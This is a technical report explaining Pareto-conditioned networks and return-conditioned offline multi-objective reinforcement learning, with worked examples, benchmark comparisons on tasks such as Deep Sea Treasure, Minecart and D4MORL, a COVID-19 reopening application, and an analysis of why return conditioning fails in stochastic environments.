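Pareto-conditioned networks, or PCN, use the vector of returns as the command. The user doesn't have to specify a utility function before training. The program tries to find the whole Pareto front, and the user then picks a point on it. The method of Reymond and colleagues has the following steps:

1. **Collect episodes.** The agent acts at random for the first few episodes.
2. **Relabel them.** For each step t of an episode, the program records the state sₜ, the number of steps hₜ left until the end, and the return vector Rₜ that the agent went on to collect. These are the inputs of a training example, and the action aₜ that the agent took is the correct answer.
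3. **Train the network.** The network gives each action a probability, and training raises the probability of the recorded action.
4. **Set a new target.** The program picks a random non-dominated return from the data, along with the length of its episode. It then picks one objective and raises it by a random amount, up to one standard deviation of that objective among the non-dominated returns.
5. **Run an episode.** The agent draws actions according to the network's probabilities. After each step, the program updates the target by subtraction, as described in the first section, but never lets the number of steps left go below 1.
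6. **Prune the data.** The program adds the new episode and discards the least useful ones to keep the dataset at a fixed size.

The program runs several episodes before it trains the network again, and repeats the process from step 2. Once training ends, the agent always takes the action with the highest probability instead of sampling one.

The training in step 3 is the same as for a program that sorts photographs into categories, except that the categories are actions. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is

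−log π(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ, Rₜ),

where π is the probability that the network gives to the recorded action. The loss is 0.69 when this probability is 0.5, and 0.11 when it is 0.9.

In step 4, the program changes only one objective so that the new target stays close to returns the network has already been trained on. It draws the starting point from the whole set of non-dominated returns so that every part of the front has a chance to improve.

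The pruning in step 6 uses the distance D from an episode's return to the nearest non-dominated return in the data, which is zero for a non-dominated episode, and the crowding distance, which is small when other returns lie close by. An episode scores −D if its crowding distance is above 0.2, and −2(D + c) otherwise, where c is a small constant. The program discards the episodes with the lowest scores. If c is 0.01, an isolated episode with D = 0.3 scores −0.3, while a crowded one with D = 0.2 scores −0.42 and is discarded first, even though it is closer to the front. Reymond and colleagues keep some dominated episodes because a dataset with only a few non-dominated ones leads the agent to produce similar episodes.

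The published method has a minor inconsistency. It discounts rewards when it calculates the returns in step 2, but subtracts undiscounted rewards in step 5. The two steps are consistent only when there is no discounting, as in the following example.

### A short episode worked by hand

Deep Sea Treasure is a standard test problem in which a submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and looks for treasure. Every move takes one unit of time, and the more valuable treasures are further away. A return of (2,−3) means the submarine found a treasure worth 2 in three moves.

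Suppose the submarine moves at random, going right, down and down, and finds the treasure worth 2. The program turns this episode into three training examples. The position gives the row and column, counted from zero.

| Position | Steps left | Return still to come | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | 3 | (2,−3) | right |
| (0,1) | 2 | (2,−2) | down |
| (1,1) | 1 | (2,−1) | down |

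In another random episode, the submarine goes straight down and finds the treasure worth 1. This adds one example, in which the correct answer is down at (0,0) with one step remaining and a return of (1,−1).

Neither return dominates the other, so the program can start from either. Suppose it picks (2,−3) and selects treasure as the objective to increase. The two treasures found so far are worth 1 and 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it adds a random amount between 0 and 0.5. If that amount is 0.4, the new target is a return of (2.4,−3) in three steps.

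No route gives that return. Suppose the agent, which still chooses its actions partly at random, goes right twice and then down three times, and finds the treasure worth 3. At its five decisions, the desired return is (2.4,−3), (2.4,−2), (2.4,−1), (2.4,0) and (2.4,1), and the number of steps left is 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. By the last decision, the desired return requires the agent to gain a unit of time, which is impossible, so the network doesn't help and the agent finds the treasure largely by luck.

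The program records this episode as a successful example of how to get (3,−5) in five steps, even though the agent was aiming for (2.4,−3). Since no known return dominates (3,−5), the episode stays in the data, and the agent can use it as the starting point for its next target.

### One state, several actions

In this example, the correct action at (0,0) is down for a target of (1,−1) and right for a target of (2,−3). A stationary policy always treats the same input in the same way. The trained network is stationary if we count the desired return and the number of steps left as part of its input, but not if we count only the state.

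The action can also change within a single episode while the state stays the same. In White's example from the first section, the agent remains in one state and chooses among rewards of (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1). Suppose an episode lasts four steps, there is no discounting, and the agent has once alternated between (3,0) and (0,3). Relabelling this episode gives four examples:

- With four steps left and (6,6) to come, choose (3,0).
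- With three steps left and (3,6) to come, choose (0,3).
- With two steps left and (3,3) to come, choose (3,0).
- With one step left and (0,3) to come, choose (0,3).

A network that has learned these examples can alternate and reach (6,6), whereas repeating (1,1) gives only (4,4). Reymond and colleagues say that the policies on the Pareto front must be deterministic and stationary, but their network can reach returns that no deterministic policy based only on the state can reach.

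### Tests against two other methods

Reymond and colleagues compared PCN with two methods that also look for the whole front and allow non-linear utilities. The radial algorithm trains a fixed number of separate policies, each of which improves the objectives in different proportions. Multi-Objective Natural Evolution Strategies (MONES) learns a probability distribution over the weights of a policy network, so each draw gives a different policy. A user of MONES has to run a policy to find out its return.

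The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs for two metrics. The hypervolume is the volume of return space that a method's solutions dominate, measured from a fixed reference point, and larger is better. The epsilon score is the largest gap between any point on the true front and the solution closest to it, where the gap is the largest difference on any one objective. Smaller is better.

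| Problem | Measure | PCN | MONES | Radial algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Sea Treasure | hypervolume | 22,845.40 ± 19.20 | 17,384.83 ± 6,521.10 | 22,437.40 ± 49.20 |
| Deep Sea Treasure | epsilon | 0.039 ± 0.087 | 0.687 ± 0.222 | 0.667 ± 0.000 |
| Minecart | hypervolume | 197.56 ± 0.70 | 123.81 ± 23.03 | 123.92 ± 0.25 |
| Minecart | epsilon | 0.271 ± 0.087 | 1.596 ± 0.889 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
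| Crossroad | hypervolume | 539.53 ± 6.27 | 429.09 ± 27.47 | 466.02 ± 31.23 |
| Crossroad | epsilon | 0.247 ± 0.172 | 0.660 ± 0.200 | 0.408 ± 0.039 |

In Deep Sea Treasure, the front has ten points and is partly concave, so methods based on weighted sums can't find all of it. The full front has a hypervolume of 22,855, and PCN's average is 9.6 lower. This would happen if four runs found every treasure and one run missed the treasure worth 74. Without that treasure, the submarine needs 19 moves instead of 17 to get anything worth more than 50, which reduces that run's hypervolume by 24 × 2 = 48, or the average over five runs by 9.6. The epsilon score is also consistent with this explanation.

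The radial algorithm found only the two ends of the front, the treasures worth 1 and 124. Its hypervolume is still 98% of the maximum because the most valuable treasure alone dominates most of the volume. The epsilon scores, 0.039 for PCN and 0.667 for the radial algorithm, better reflect how much more choice PCN offers the user.

In Minecart, the ore-collecting problem mentioned earlier, fuel use is the third objective. The cart can carry 1.5 units of ore, and most of PCN's policies fill it completely, each with a different mix. The other methods found only a few of the possible mixes and used more fuel.

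In Crossroad, the agent controls the traffic lights where a two-lane road meets a single-lane road, and receives an image of the traffic as input. Its objectives are to let many cars through and to keep waiting times short. PCN's solutions dominated all those from the other two methods except the policy of never changing the lights, which all three methods found.

Reymond and colleagues also built Walkroom, a grid with two to nine dimensions, to test more objectives. Each dimension has its own objective, and moving one step along a dimension lowers the return on its objective by one. The agent must reach an uneven border, where each point gives a different best trade-off. They ran each method 20 times for each number of dimensions.

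With up to four objectives, MONES matched or beat PCN on the epsilon score, probably because PCN missed a few points on the front and this score depends entirely on the worst miss. PCN generally did better on hypervolume and on the average gap. With five or more objectives, MONES did much worse than PCN. The radial algorithm did poorly throughout, and running it with more than five objectives required too much computation because it needs a separate policy for each region of the front.

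### Reopening Belgium after a lockdown

*Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) applied PCN to the end of Belgium's first lockdown. It used a model by Abrams and colleagues that epidemiologists had fitted to Belgian hospital data and antibody surveys. The model divides the population into ten age groups and tracks how many people in each are susceptible, infected, in hospital, in intensive care, recovered or dead.

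The simulation starts on 1 March 2020 and goes into lockdown on 14 March. From 4 May until the end of August, the agent sets the rules once a week. Its action consists of three numbers between 0 and 1, which give the shares of normal contacts to allow at work, at school and in leisure time. If C stands for the usual contacts between age groups in each setting, the contacts under the new rules are

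C(home) + p₁ × [C(work) + C(transport)] + p₂ × C(school) + p₃ × [C(leisure) + C(other)].

During the lockdown, p₁ was 0.2, p₂ was 0 and p₃ was 0.1. Schools close for the summer holidays in July and August whatever the agent chooses.

The agent has two objectives. One is to limit new hospital admissions or new infections, depending on the experiment. The other is to limit the number of contacts people lose, a rough measure of the burden on society.

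The original PCN chooses from a short list of actions. To handle continuous actions, the new version's network outputs the action's three numbers directly, and training minimises the squared difference between them and the recorded action. During training, the program adds random noise to the actions so that the agent tries new ones.

With this change, the network may average two good actions into a bad one. Schmidhuber describes a game in which two equally long paths lead around an obstacle, one on each side. A network that gives probabilities to actions can learn to choose each path half the time, but one that minimises squared error would learn the average of the two steering angles and drive into the obstacle. In the epidemic, an agent that has seen similar results from opening schools and from opening workplaces might open both halfway, which could have a different effect. Reymond, Hayes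 and colleagues don't report such a problem.

The experiments compared PCN with 100 fixed policies, each of which keeps restrictions at one level throughout. They used two versions of the epidemic model, one deterministic and one where chance affects how many people fall ill or recover. The scales in the table run from 0 to 1. The hypervolumes are for hospital admissions and lost contacts, even when the agent trained on infections. The last two columns show how far the average result was from the requested return.

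| Training objective | Epidemic model | Hypervolume | Average mismatch | Worst mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital admissions | deterministic | 0.679 | 0.007 | 0.046 |
| Hospital admissions | random | 0.674 | 0.024 | 0.068 |
| Infections | deterministic | 0.668 | 0.008 | 0.056 |
| Infections | random | 0.659 | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| None (fixed policies) | – | 0.600 | – | – |

PCN's policies dominated almost all of the fixed ones. For some levels of social burden, they led to more than 20,000 fewer hospital admissions than a fixed policy. Much of this advantage comes from timing. Many of PCN's policies keep the lockdown in place at first, then relax it gradually, at different dates and speeds. Even the strictest policy allows more work and leisure contacts from the end of July, when the epidemic has mostly died out.

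The agents generally came close to the returns that the researchers requested. When an agent trained on hospital admissions, the average mismatch was 0.007 in the deterministic model, or about 1,059 admissions, and more than three times as large in the random model, at 0.024, or about 3,633 admissions. (The paper gives the two admission counts in the opposite order, but this order fits the proportions.) When the agent trained on infections, randomness made much less difference.

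The method worked on the random model partly because taking the same action in the same state leads to similar results each time, so the agent can make up for a slightly bad week later. The researchers also added noise to the returns during training to keep the network from memorising the exact outcome of each episode.

Chance still made some policies look better than they were. When the researchers plotted the recorded returns for infections, policies from the random model appeared to dominate almost all those from the deterministic model. Reymond, Hayes and colleagues explain that the same policy can lead to more or fewer infections by luck, and the program keeps the episodes with the best results. A user who picks one of these recorded returns may therefore be choosing a lucky outcome that the policy doesn't achieve on average. This weakness becomes serious in problems where luck has a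 larger effect on the results.

Another problem, unrelated to chance, arose when some agents trained on hospital admissions lifted restrictions shortly before the simulation ended. Infections rose quickly, but most of the resulting admissions would have come after 31 August, so they didn't count. Other policies had similar returns without the late surge, so users couldn't tell from the return vector alone which kind of policy they were getting. The researchers recommend that experts carefully examine a policy's behaviour before using it.

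### Later comparisons

Later methods have slightly improved on PCN's published results. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a method that found the full front of Deep Sea Treasure in all five runs, giving a hypervolume of 22,855.0. In Minecart it scored 198.17, compared with 197.56 for PCN. The paper calculates that no set of solutions can score more than 199.78 there, so there was little room to improve.

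This newer method also uses one network for many policies, but it selects among them with random numbers that have no meaning to the user, so the user has to try many settings and measure the results to find good policies. In a sample of 10,000 runs of the trained Minecart policies, 8,236 lasted the full 1,000 steps without the cart finishing its trip, and only 247 were on the Pareto front. PCN takes the desired return as its input, so a user can ask for a certain mix of ores.

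PCN did less well in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which tested 24 configurations of PCN on each problem and used the best one. In deterministic Minecart, PCN had a hypervolume of 106.7, compared with 136.2 for the paper's best new method and 77.4 for an older method, Envelope Q-learning. The order was reversed for average utility across many weighted sums, with Envelope Q-learning at 0.38, PCN at 0.30 and the new method at 0.27.

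The Minecart hypervolumes are not comparable with PCN's original score of 197.56, because the 2024 paper used a discount factor of 0.99 and the original experiments probably used no discounting. Discounting may also have disadvantaged PCN if the program subtracted undiscounted rewards from the target, as the published algorithm does. The new methods had a further advantage because they can randomise, which lets them cover the front more densely.

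The 2024 paper left PCN out of the version of Minecart where the amount of ore is random, because PCN assumes that repeating an episode's actions will give the same return. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, did include it in this version. They also introduced a method with a guarantee, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which searches for the front one point at a time:

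1. It picks a reference point, which is a return vector that it wants to beat on every objective.
2. It trains an agent to beat the reference point by as much as possible on the objective where the margin is smallest.
3. If the agent succeeds, IPRO adds the new return to its solutions. It then rules out everything that this return dominates, and everything that would be better on every objective, since the agent would have found it.
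4. If the agent fails, IPRO rules out everything that beats the reference point on every objective.

The process stops when any undiscovered point must lie within a user-chosen distance of the known solutions. IPRO is guaranteed to reach this stage if step 2 always works perfectly. With a permitted error of a tenth of each objective's range, it takes at most 10² − 9² = 19 rounds for two objectives and 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 for four. PCN has no such guarantee, and neither does IPRO when it uses neural networks, because they can fail to find a policy that exists.

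IPRO combines the two designs in this report. Its networks receive the reference point as an input, much as PCN's network receives a target, and they also receive the accumulated reward as part of the state.

The table gives the largest distance from any point on the best known front to the nearest solution, so smaller is better. Röpke and colleagues ran IPRO with three learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN. The last column gives the better result from two methods that use weighted sums.

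| Problem | PCN | IPRO, PPO | IPRO, A2C | IPRO, DQN | Weighted sums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Sea Treasure | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Minecart (random) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1.11 | 0.42 |
| Reacher | 18.95 | 5.75 | 2.84 | 15.02 | 8.5 |

In Deep Sea Treasure, PCN found the whole Pareto front and needed fewer steps than IPRO because it learns many policies at once. In Minecart, PCN did about as well as one version of IPRO, despite the environment's randomness. This may be because the state includes the amount of ore in the cart, so an agent that has had bad luck can use that information to keep mining. The weighted-sum methods did best in Minecart because its designers gave it a front without concave parts.

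PCN had the largest error of all in Reacher, where a robot arm with two joints tries to stay close to four targets at once. It also had the lowest scores in Reacher in the 2024 comparison. Neither paper explains these results, but exploration is a likely cause. PCN never works out which actions would improve a return, so it relies partly on luck to find better episodes, a problem Kumar and colleagues had warned about in agents with a single reward. Randomness in the environment can't be the cause, since Reacher is deterministic. The number of objectives is probably not the whole explanation either, because PCN handled up to nine in Walkroom, although the other methods there were weaker.

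## Pareto-efficient decision agents: return conditioning from recorded data

Pareto-conditioned networks have to find good episodes by trial and error. A program can avoid this by learning from recordings of agents that already perform well. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced a family of such programs, called Pareto-efficient decision agents (PEDA). PEDA adapts two earlier single-reward designs, the decision transformer and a simpler network called RvS.

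### Predicting the next action

A transformer predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied this to an agent's history by writing each episode as

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action and Rₜ is the return still to come. The method works as follows:

1. Cut the recorded episodes into stretches of K steps.
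2. Train the network to predict each action from the earlier items in its stretch, including the current state and return.
3. To run the agent, supply a starting state and a target return, and take the predicted action.
4. Subtract the reward received from the target, add the new state to the sequence, and repeat.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trained only on random walks on a graph, where it loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. At each point, the agent conditions on the highest return that looks possible from there, which selects the action that led to the goal soonest in those walks. It can therefore follow the best part of one walk and then the best part of another.

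The decision transformer averaged 74.7 on nine datasets of simulated robots, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Plain imitation of the data averaged 46.4, and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which gives cautious estimates for actions that are rare in the data, averaged 63.9. Part of the transformer's advantage over imitation comes from picking out the good episodes. On one walking dataset, imitating only the best 10% of the data scored 78.8, while the transformer scored 74.0.

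The transformer may not be necessary. In *RvS* (short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning"), Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) got similar results with an ordinary two-layer network whose only inputs are the current state and a target. The target is the average reward per remaining step, so an agent that should earn 300 more points in 100 steps gets a target of 3. They often needed a larger network than usual, which makes sense because the network has to store a policy for every target. RvS did relatively poorly when the data came from random behaviour.

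### Asking for several returns at once

Zhu and colleagues replaced the single return with a vector and added the user's preferences as a second input, given as weights that sum to 1, such as 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for saving energy. When the transformer received the weights as a separate item in the sequence, they tended not to affect its output, so Zhu and colleagues attached them to every state, action and return. They call the resulting agent MODT(P) and the RvS-based version MORvS(P).

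With one reward, a user who wants the best result can ask for a very high return. This doesn't work with conflicting objectives. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot earns up to 5 points per step for speed and up to 5 for saving energy. If it stands still with its motors off, it gets 5 for energy but 1 for speed. A target of 2,500 on both objectives over 500 steps would require it to run at full speed with its motors off. No recorded episode does this, so the network has no examples of how to respond to such a target.

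Zhu and colleagues therefore fit a linear regression that predicts a suitable return from the weights. The table shows this with three made-up episodes. The first number in each pair is the return for speed and the second is for energy.

| Weight on speed | Recorded return | Target from the regression | Highest recorded value of each objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | (2400,1600) | (2467,1667) | (2400,2400) |
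| 0.5 | (2200,2200) | (2067,2067) | (2400,2400) |
| 0.2 | (1600,2400) | (1667,2467) | (2400,2400) |

The targets in the third column change with the weights and are close to returns the network was trained on. The target in the last column is the same for every user and far from the return of any recorded episode. The regression fits a straight line to a curved front, so its targets here are slightly too high at the ends and too low in the middle.

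Zhu and colleagues fitted the regression line only to expert data, because including poor episodes would set the targets too low. An agent trained on amateur data therefore still gets some help from expert data. They suggest that using only the best episodes for each set of weights would work about as well.

### The D4MORL dataset

To test their agents, Zhu and colleagues built D4MORL, a collection of 1.8 million recorded episodes from six simulated robot tasks:

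- HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d trade speed against energy.
- Ant trades distance in one direction against distance in another.
- Hopper trades running against jumping, and a second version adds energy as a third objective.

The recordings come from policies trained with an earlier method, PGMORL, which produces policies for different weightings of the objectives. There are about 70 policies for Ant and 2,445 for the three-objective Hopper. For each episode, the program draws a set of weights and runs the policy that fits them best.

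The expert data come from running these policies unchanged. For the amateur data, the program multiplies the action by a random factor between 0.35 and 1.65 at 65% of steps. It leaves the action unchanged at the other 35%, except in Swimmer, where it picks a completely random action at those steps.

The weights come from three distributions. One spreads them evenly over the achievable range, and the other two concentrate them around equal weights. For two objectives, the formula for the narrowest distribution puts almost every weight between one-third and two-thirds. There are 50,000 episodes for each combination of six tasks, two levels of data quality and three distributions, or 1.8 million episodes in total.

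Expert episodes aren't necessarily optimal. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) criticises the data because PGMORL can get stuck on policies that look best only when compared with similar ones. The robots also behave almost deterministically. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) notes that most tests of learning from recorded data are nearly deterministic too, so good scores on them are little evidence that a method can cope with lucky episodes.

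### Results

Zhu and colleagues tested each agent with 501 evenly spaced sets of weights, or 325 for the three-objective task. The table gives the average hypervolume over three training runs on the widest distribution. Hypervolume is in millions for Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, tens of millions for Hopper, tens of thousands for Swimmer, and tens of billions for the three-objective Hopper.

| Task | Expert policies | MODT(P), expert data | MORvS(P), expert data | Amateur policies | MODT(P), amateur data | MORvS(P), amateur data |
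| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 6.32 | 6.21 | 6.41 | 5.61 | 5.92 | 6.07 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.79 | 5.73 | 5.78 | 5.68 | 5.69 | 5.77 |
| Hopper | 2.09 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1.97 | 1.81 | 1.76 |
| Hopper, 3 objectives | 3.73 | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.09 | 1.04 | 2.77 |
| Swimmer | 3.25 | 3.15 | 3.24 | 2.11 | 1.67 | 2.79 |
| Walker2d | 5.21 | 4.89 | 5.14 | 4.99 | 3.10 | 4.98 |

In HalfCheetah, MORvS(P) nearly matched the expert policies, even when it learned from amateur data. The paper's introduction gives its scores as 5.77 and 5.76 million, slightly lower than in the results tables. The method of generating the amateur data probably helped. The random factor averages 1, so the amateur's average action in a given state is the expert's action, and a network trained on squared error learns the average action. The noise also did little harm to plain imitation with the weights as input, which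 scored 5.54 million on expert data and 5.46 million on amateur data.

Hypervolume makes the differences in HalfCheetah look small. No policy can earn more than 2,500 on either objective, so the hypervolume, measured from zero, can't exceed 6.25 million. The expert policies already cover 93% of that.

The agents did worst in the three-objective Hopper, where even MORvS(P) fell 8% short of the expert policies. In the two-objective Hopper and in Walker2d, many of their solutions were dominated by others. The transformer also performed poorly on amateur data. It scored higher without the weights as an input in Walker2d (3.76 versus 3.10) and the three-objective Hopper (1.64 versus 1.04).

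When Zhu and colleagues trained MORvS(P) on amateur HalfCheetah data from the narrowest distribution, it scored 4.80 million instead of 5.77 million. That was still higher than the 4.21 million scored by the policies that produced the data.

### What the target contributes

Zhu and colleagues also tested how much the vector of returns matters by replacing it with the weighted sum of the returns. They trained this variant both with and without the weights as a separate input. The table gives hypervolumes, in millions, for the HalfCheetah expert data.

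| Agent | Vector of returns | Single weighted return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer with weights | 5.73 | 5.70 |
| RvS with weights | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| Transformer without weights | 5.59 | 4.43 |
| RvS without weights | 4.19 | 2.89 |

The vector is the network's main source of information about which trade-off the user wants when the network isn't given the weights. If the network does receive the weights, adding the vector barely changes the hypervolume but makes results more consistent between training runs.

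This is expected because Zhu and colleagues assume that the user's utility is a weighted sum, so the best action depends only on the state and the weights. The target return steers the policy toward imitating good episodes instead of bad ones, but it isn't needed to express the utility.

A user with a non-linear utility could skip the regression and choose a target directly, but the data may not contain episodes that reach it. In the mining example, policies trained for weighted sums would never choose the mixed site, so recordings of them wouldn't show how to reach it. There is also little evidence that the agents can hit a target on each objective separately. MORvS(P) followed its targets closely in the two-objective tasks, but Zhu and colleagues measured this with a weighted sum of the returns, which can be right even if the individual returns are wrong.

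### Later methods on the same data

Some later methods don't use a target return. *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses D4MORL to test agents that stay close to the recorded behaviour, and the version that did best overall uses a diffusion model. *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this version as choosing actions from the state and the weights, and learning a separate value estimate for each objective. *FairDICE* (2025), which aims for fair results across objectives, also uses D4MORL. According to *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), which reproduces its experiments, FairDICE trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions.

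*MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion planner that still takes both weights and returns as inputs. A diffusion model gradually turns random noise into a realistic example, as image generators do. MODULI generates a sequence of future states, up to 32 steps long, and a second network predicts the action that leads to the next state.

MODULI also avoids impossible targets in a different way. It scales each recorded return relative to episodes with nearly the same weights, so that a target of (1,1) means "as good as the best recorded results for these weights". In the made-up example, (1,1) corresponds to (2400,1600) for a user who puts a weight of 0.8 on speed, and to (2200,2200) for one with equal weights. The agent can then always use (1,1) as its target.

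Yuan and colleagues tested scaling returns over the whole dataset instead, so that (1,1) means the maximum of every objective. On expert data, the hypervolume fell from 5.20 million to 2.70 million in Walker2d and from 20.7 million to 14.8 million in Hopper. This supports Zhu and colleagues' argument against asking for the maximum of every objective at once.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the same scaling and also always request a return of (1,1). Their model, FP2, generates short sequences of states and actions with a technique closely related to diffusion. They train it first on a broad set of episodes and then on the best ones, which are rare. Only 102 of the 50,000 expert episodes for Ant are non-dominated.

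The next table compares hypervolumes on amateur data, in the same units as before.

| Task | MORvS(P) | MODULI | FP2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 6.07 | 6.08 | 6.14 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.77 | 5.76 | 5.78 |
| Hopper | 1.76 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Hopper, 3 objectives | 2.77 | 3.33 | 3.60 |
| Swimmer | 2.79 | 3.20 | 3.08 |
| Walker2d | 4.98 | 5.06 | 5.15 |

MODULI and FP2 improved most on the tasks where MORvS(P) was weak. In HalfCheetah there was almost no room for improvement, and with expert data both methods matched the expert policies' score of 5.79 million, but they offer a finer choice of trade-offs. Sparsity, the average squared distance between neighbouring solutions, implies a typical gap of about 82 points of return for MORvS(P), 26 for MODULI and 22 for FP2. However, *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) warns that sparsity can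 mislead when methods find different numbers of solutions.

Yuan and colleagues also removed the 30% of episodes with the most extreme weights, to see whether agents could handle preferences missing from the data. On the HalfCheetah expert data, MORvS(P) then scored 5.46 million, MODULI scored 5.76 million, and FP2 scored 5.79 million, the same as its score with the full data.

A high hypervolume doesn't mean an agent does what the user asks. An agent could have a perfect hypervolume even if it ran fast when asked to save energy and saved energy when asked to run fast. So Yang and colleagues also measure how well results match the requested weights, on a scale from 0 to 1. FP2 scored above 0.9 in most tests. But in Hopper, with gaps in the expert data, its second stage of training raised the hypervolume from 20.1 to 20.8 million while the match score fell from 0.92 to 0.56.

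MODULI and FP2 keep the target at (1,1) throughout the episode, whereas the decision transformer subtracts each reward from its target. MODULI and FP2 therefore don't need a reward signal after training, but their target doesn't reflect the rewards already collected. This does no harm when the utility is a weighted sum. In the two-step fairness example, however, the agent would get the same inputs at the second step whether it had received (4,0) or (0,4), so it couldn't reliably even out the totals.

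## Why conditioning on a return goes wrong when outcomes depend on luck

A recorded return depends on what the agent did and on how lucky it was. Pareto-conditioned networks and the decision transformer treat every recorded action as a correct example of how to get the return that followed. This is safe if repeating the actions gives the same result, but when chance affects the result, the agent can be conditioning on a return that an earlier episode reached only by luck.

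### The luckiest return in Space Traders

In Space Traders, the delivery problem with three routes for each of two legs, a return-conditioned agent would probably choose the riskiest plan. This is a calculation from the probabilities that Vamplew and colleagues published, not an experimental result.

A successful episode returns (1,0), (1,−6), (1,−8), (1,−10), (1,−12), (1,−14), (1,−16), (1,−20) or (1,−22), and each comes from only one of the nine plans. A failed episode returns 0 on the first objective and at most 0 on the second. The return (1,0), which comes from two lucky teleports, therefore dominates all the others.

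A Pareto-conditioned network picks its training targets from the non-dominated returns in its data. Once an episode has returned (1,0), that is the only non-dominated return. The program normally raises the target by up to one standard deviation of the non-dominated returns, but the standard deviation of a single return is zero, so the target stays at (1,0). The agent learns to teleport both ways, which succeeds in only 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of episodes, but to the user the plan appears to take no time and never fail.

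The user's requirement of at least 88% success does not help. All nine successful returns have 1 as their first component, so they all seem to meet it, and (1,0) is the fastest of them.

The network could carry out the best deterministic plan if someone asked for (1,−16). It would take Direct from planet A, subtract the reward of (0,−6), and take Indirect from B to get the remaining (1,−10). This plan succeeds 90% of the time. But nothing in the recorded returns identifies (1,−16) as the one to ask for, and six other returns dominate it. The program would also tend to delete episodes with this return when it prunes its data. If both objectives are rescaled from 0 to 1, (1,−16) is about 0.73 away from (1,0), so its pruning score is −0.73 at best. Surplus copies of (1,0) score about −0.02, using the same small constant as the earlier pruning example, so the program would keep them instead.

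Asking for "at least (1,−16)" would not work either. Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) trained agents to follow such commands in *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, but only for choosing among six fixed rewards and balancing a pole. In Space Traders, seven plans can satisfy the command, and an agent trained on random episodes would follow the right one only about 16% of the time.

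### Which actions came before a return

In Space Traders the agent gets (1,0) as often as any policy could, and the fault lies in the request. In other problems, the network also responds badly to a sensible request. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what a network learns if it has unlimited data:

P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

Here g is the requested return, β(a | s) is how often the recorded agent took action a in state s, and P(g | s, a) is how often that action led to g. An agent is most likely to get g by choosing the action with the highest P(g | s, a). The network instead learns how often each action was taken when the return was g, which also depends on β(a | s).

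Suppose a good action gives a return of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 otherwise, while a bad action gives 1 in only 10% of cases. The recorded agent took the good action 10% of the time and the bad action 90% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the episodes that returned 1, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. A network conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always taking the good action would average 0.9. Conditioning on 0, the only other recorded return, does no better.

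Asking for a particular return can also rule out the best action. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, one action always gives a return a little below 1, say 0.9, and the other gives 1 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise. If the agent asks for 1, it always takes the second action and gets an average return of 0.1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that, in general, asking for a high return favours actions with good best-case outcomes (a high upper tail) over actions with a high average return.

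In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba give a gambling example in which the training data comes from an agent that chose equally often among three actions. The first always pays 1, the second pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the third never pays exactly 1. Of the episodes that paid 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used the gamble. An agent that copies these proportions earns (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) = −0.17 on average, however much data it has. After training, Pareto-conditioned networks always take the most likely action, which would solve this example but not the previous one.

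### Training that makes a perfect policy worse

Collecting new episodes may not correct these errors. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows that training can damage a policy that was already optimal.

Their example has two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1. Each episode starts in state 0 and lasts one step. The agent is asked to finish in one of the two states, chosen with equal probability. Its action leads to the state with the same number with probability α and to the other state with probability 1 − α. When α = 0.6, the best policy chooses the action that matches the request, which succeeds 60% of the time.

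Suppose the agent starts with this policy and runs 1,000 episodes, 500 for each request. The program then relabels each episode with the state where it ended.

| Final state | Episodes with action 0 | Episodes with action 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 200 |
| 1 | 200 | 300 |

Of the 500 episodes that ended in state 0, 200 were failed attempts to reach state 1. Relabelling turns these 200 into examples of how to reach state 0. The network therefore learns to choose the matching action with probability 0.6 instead of 1, and its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. In the next round, the agent still takes each action 500 times in total, so the table stays the same and the policy never recovers.

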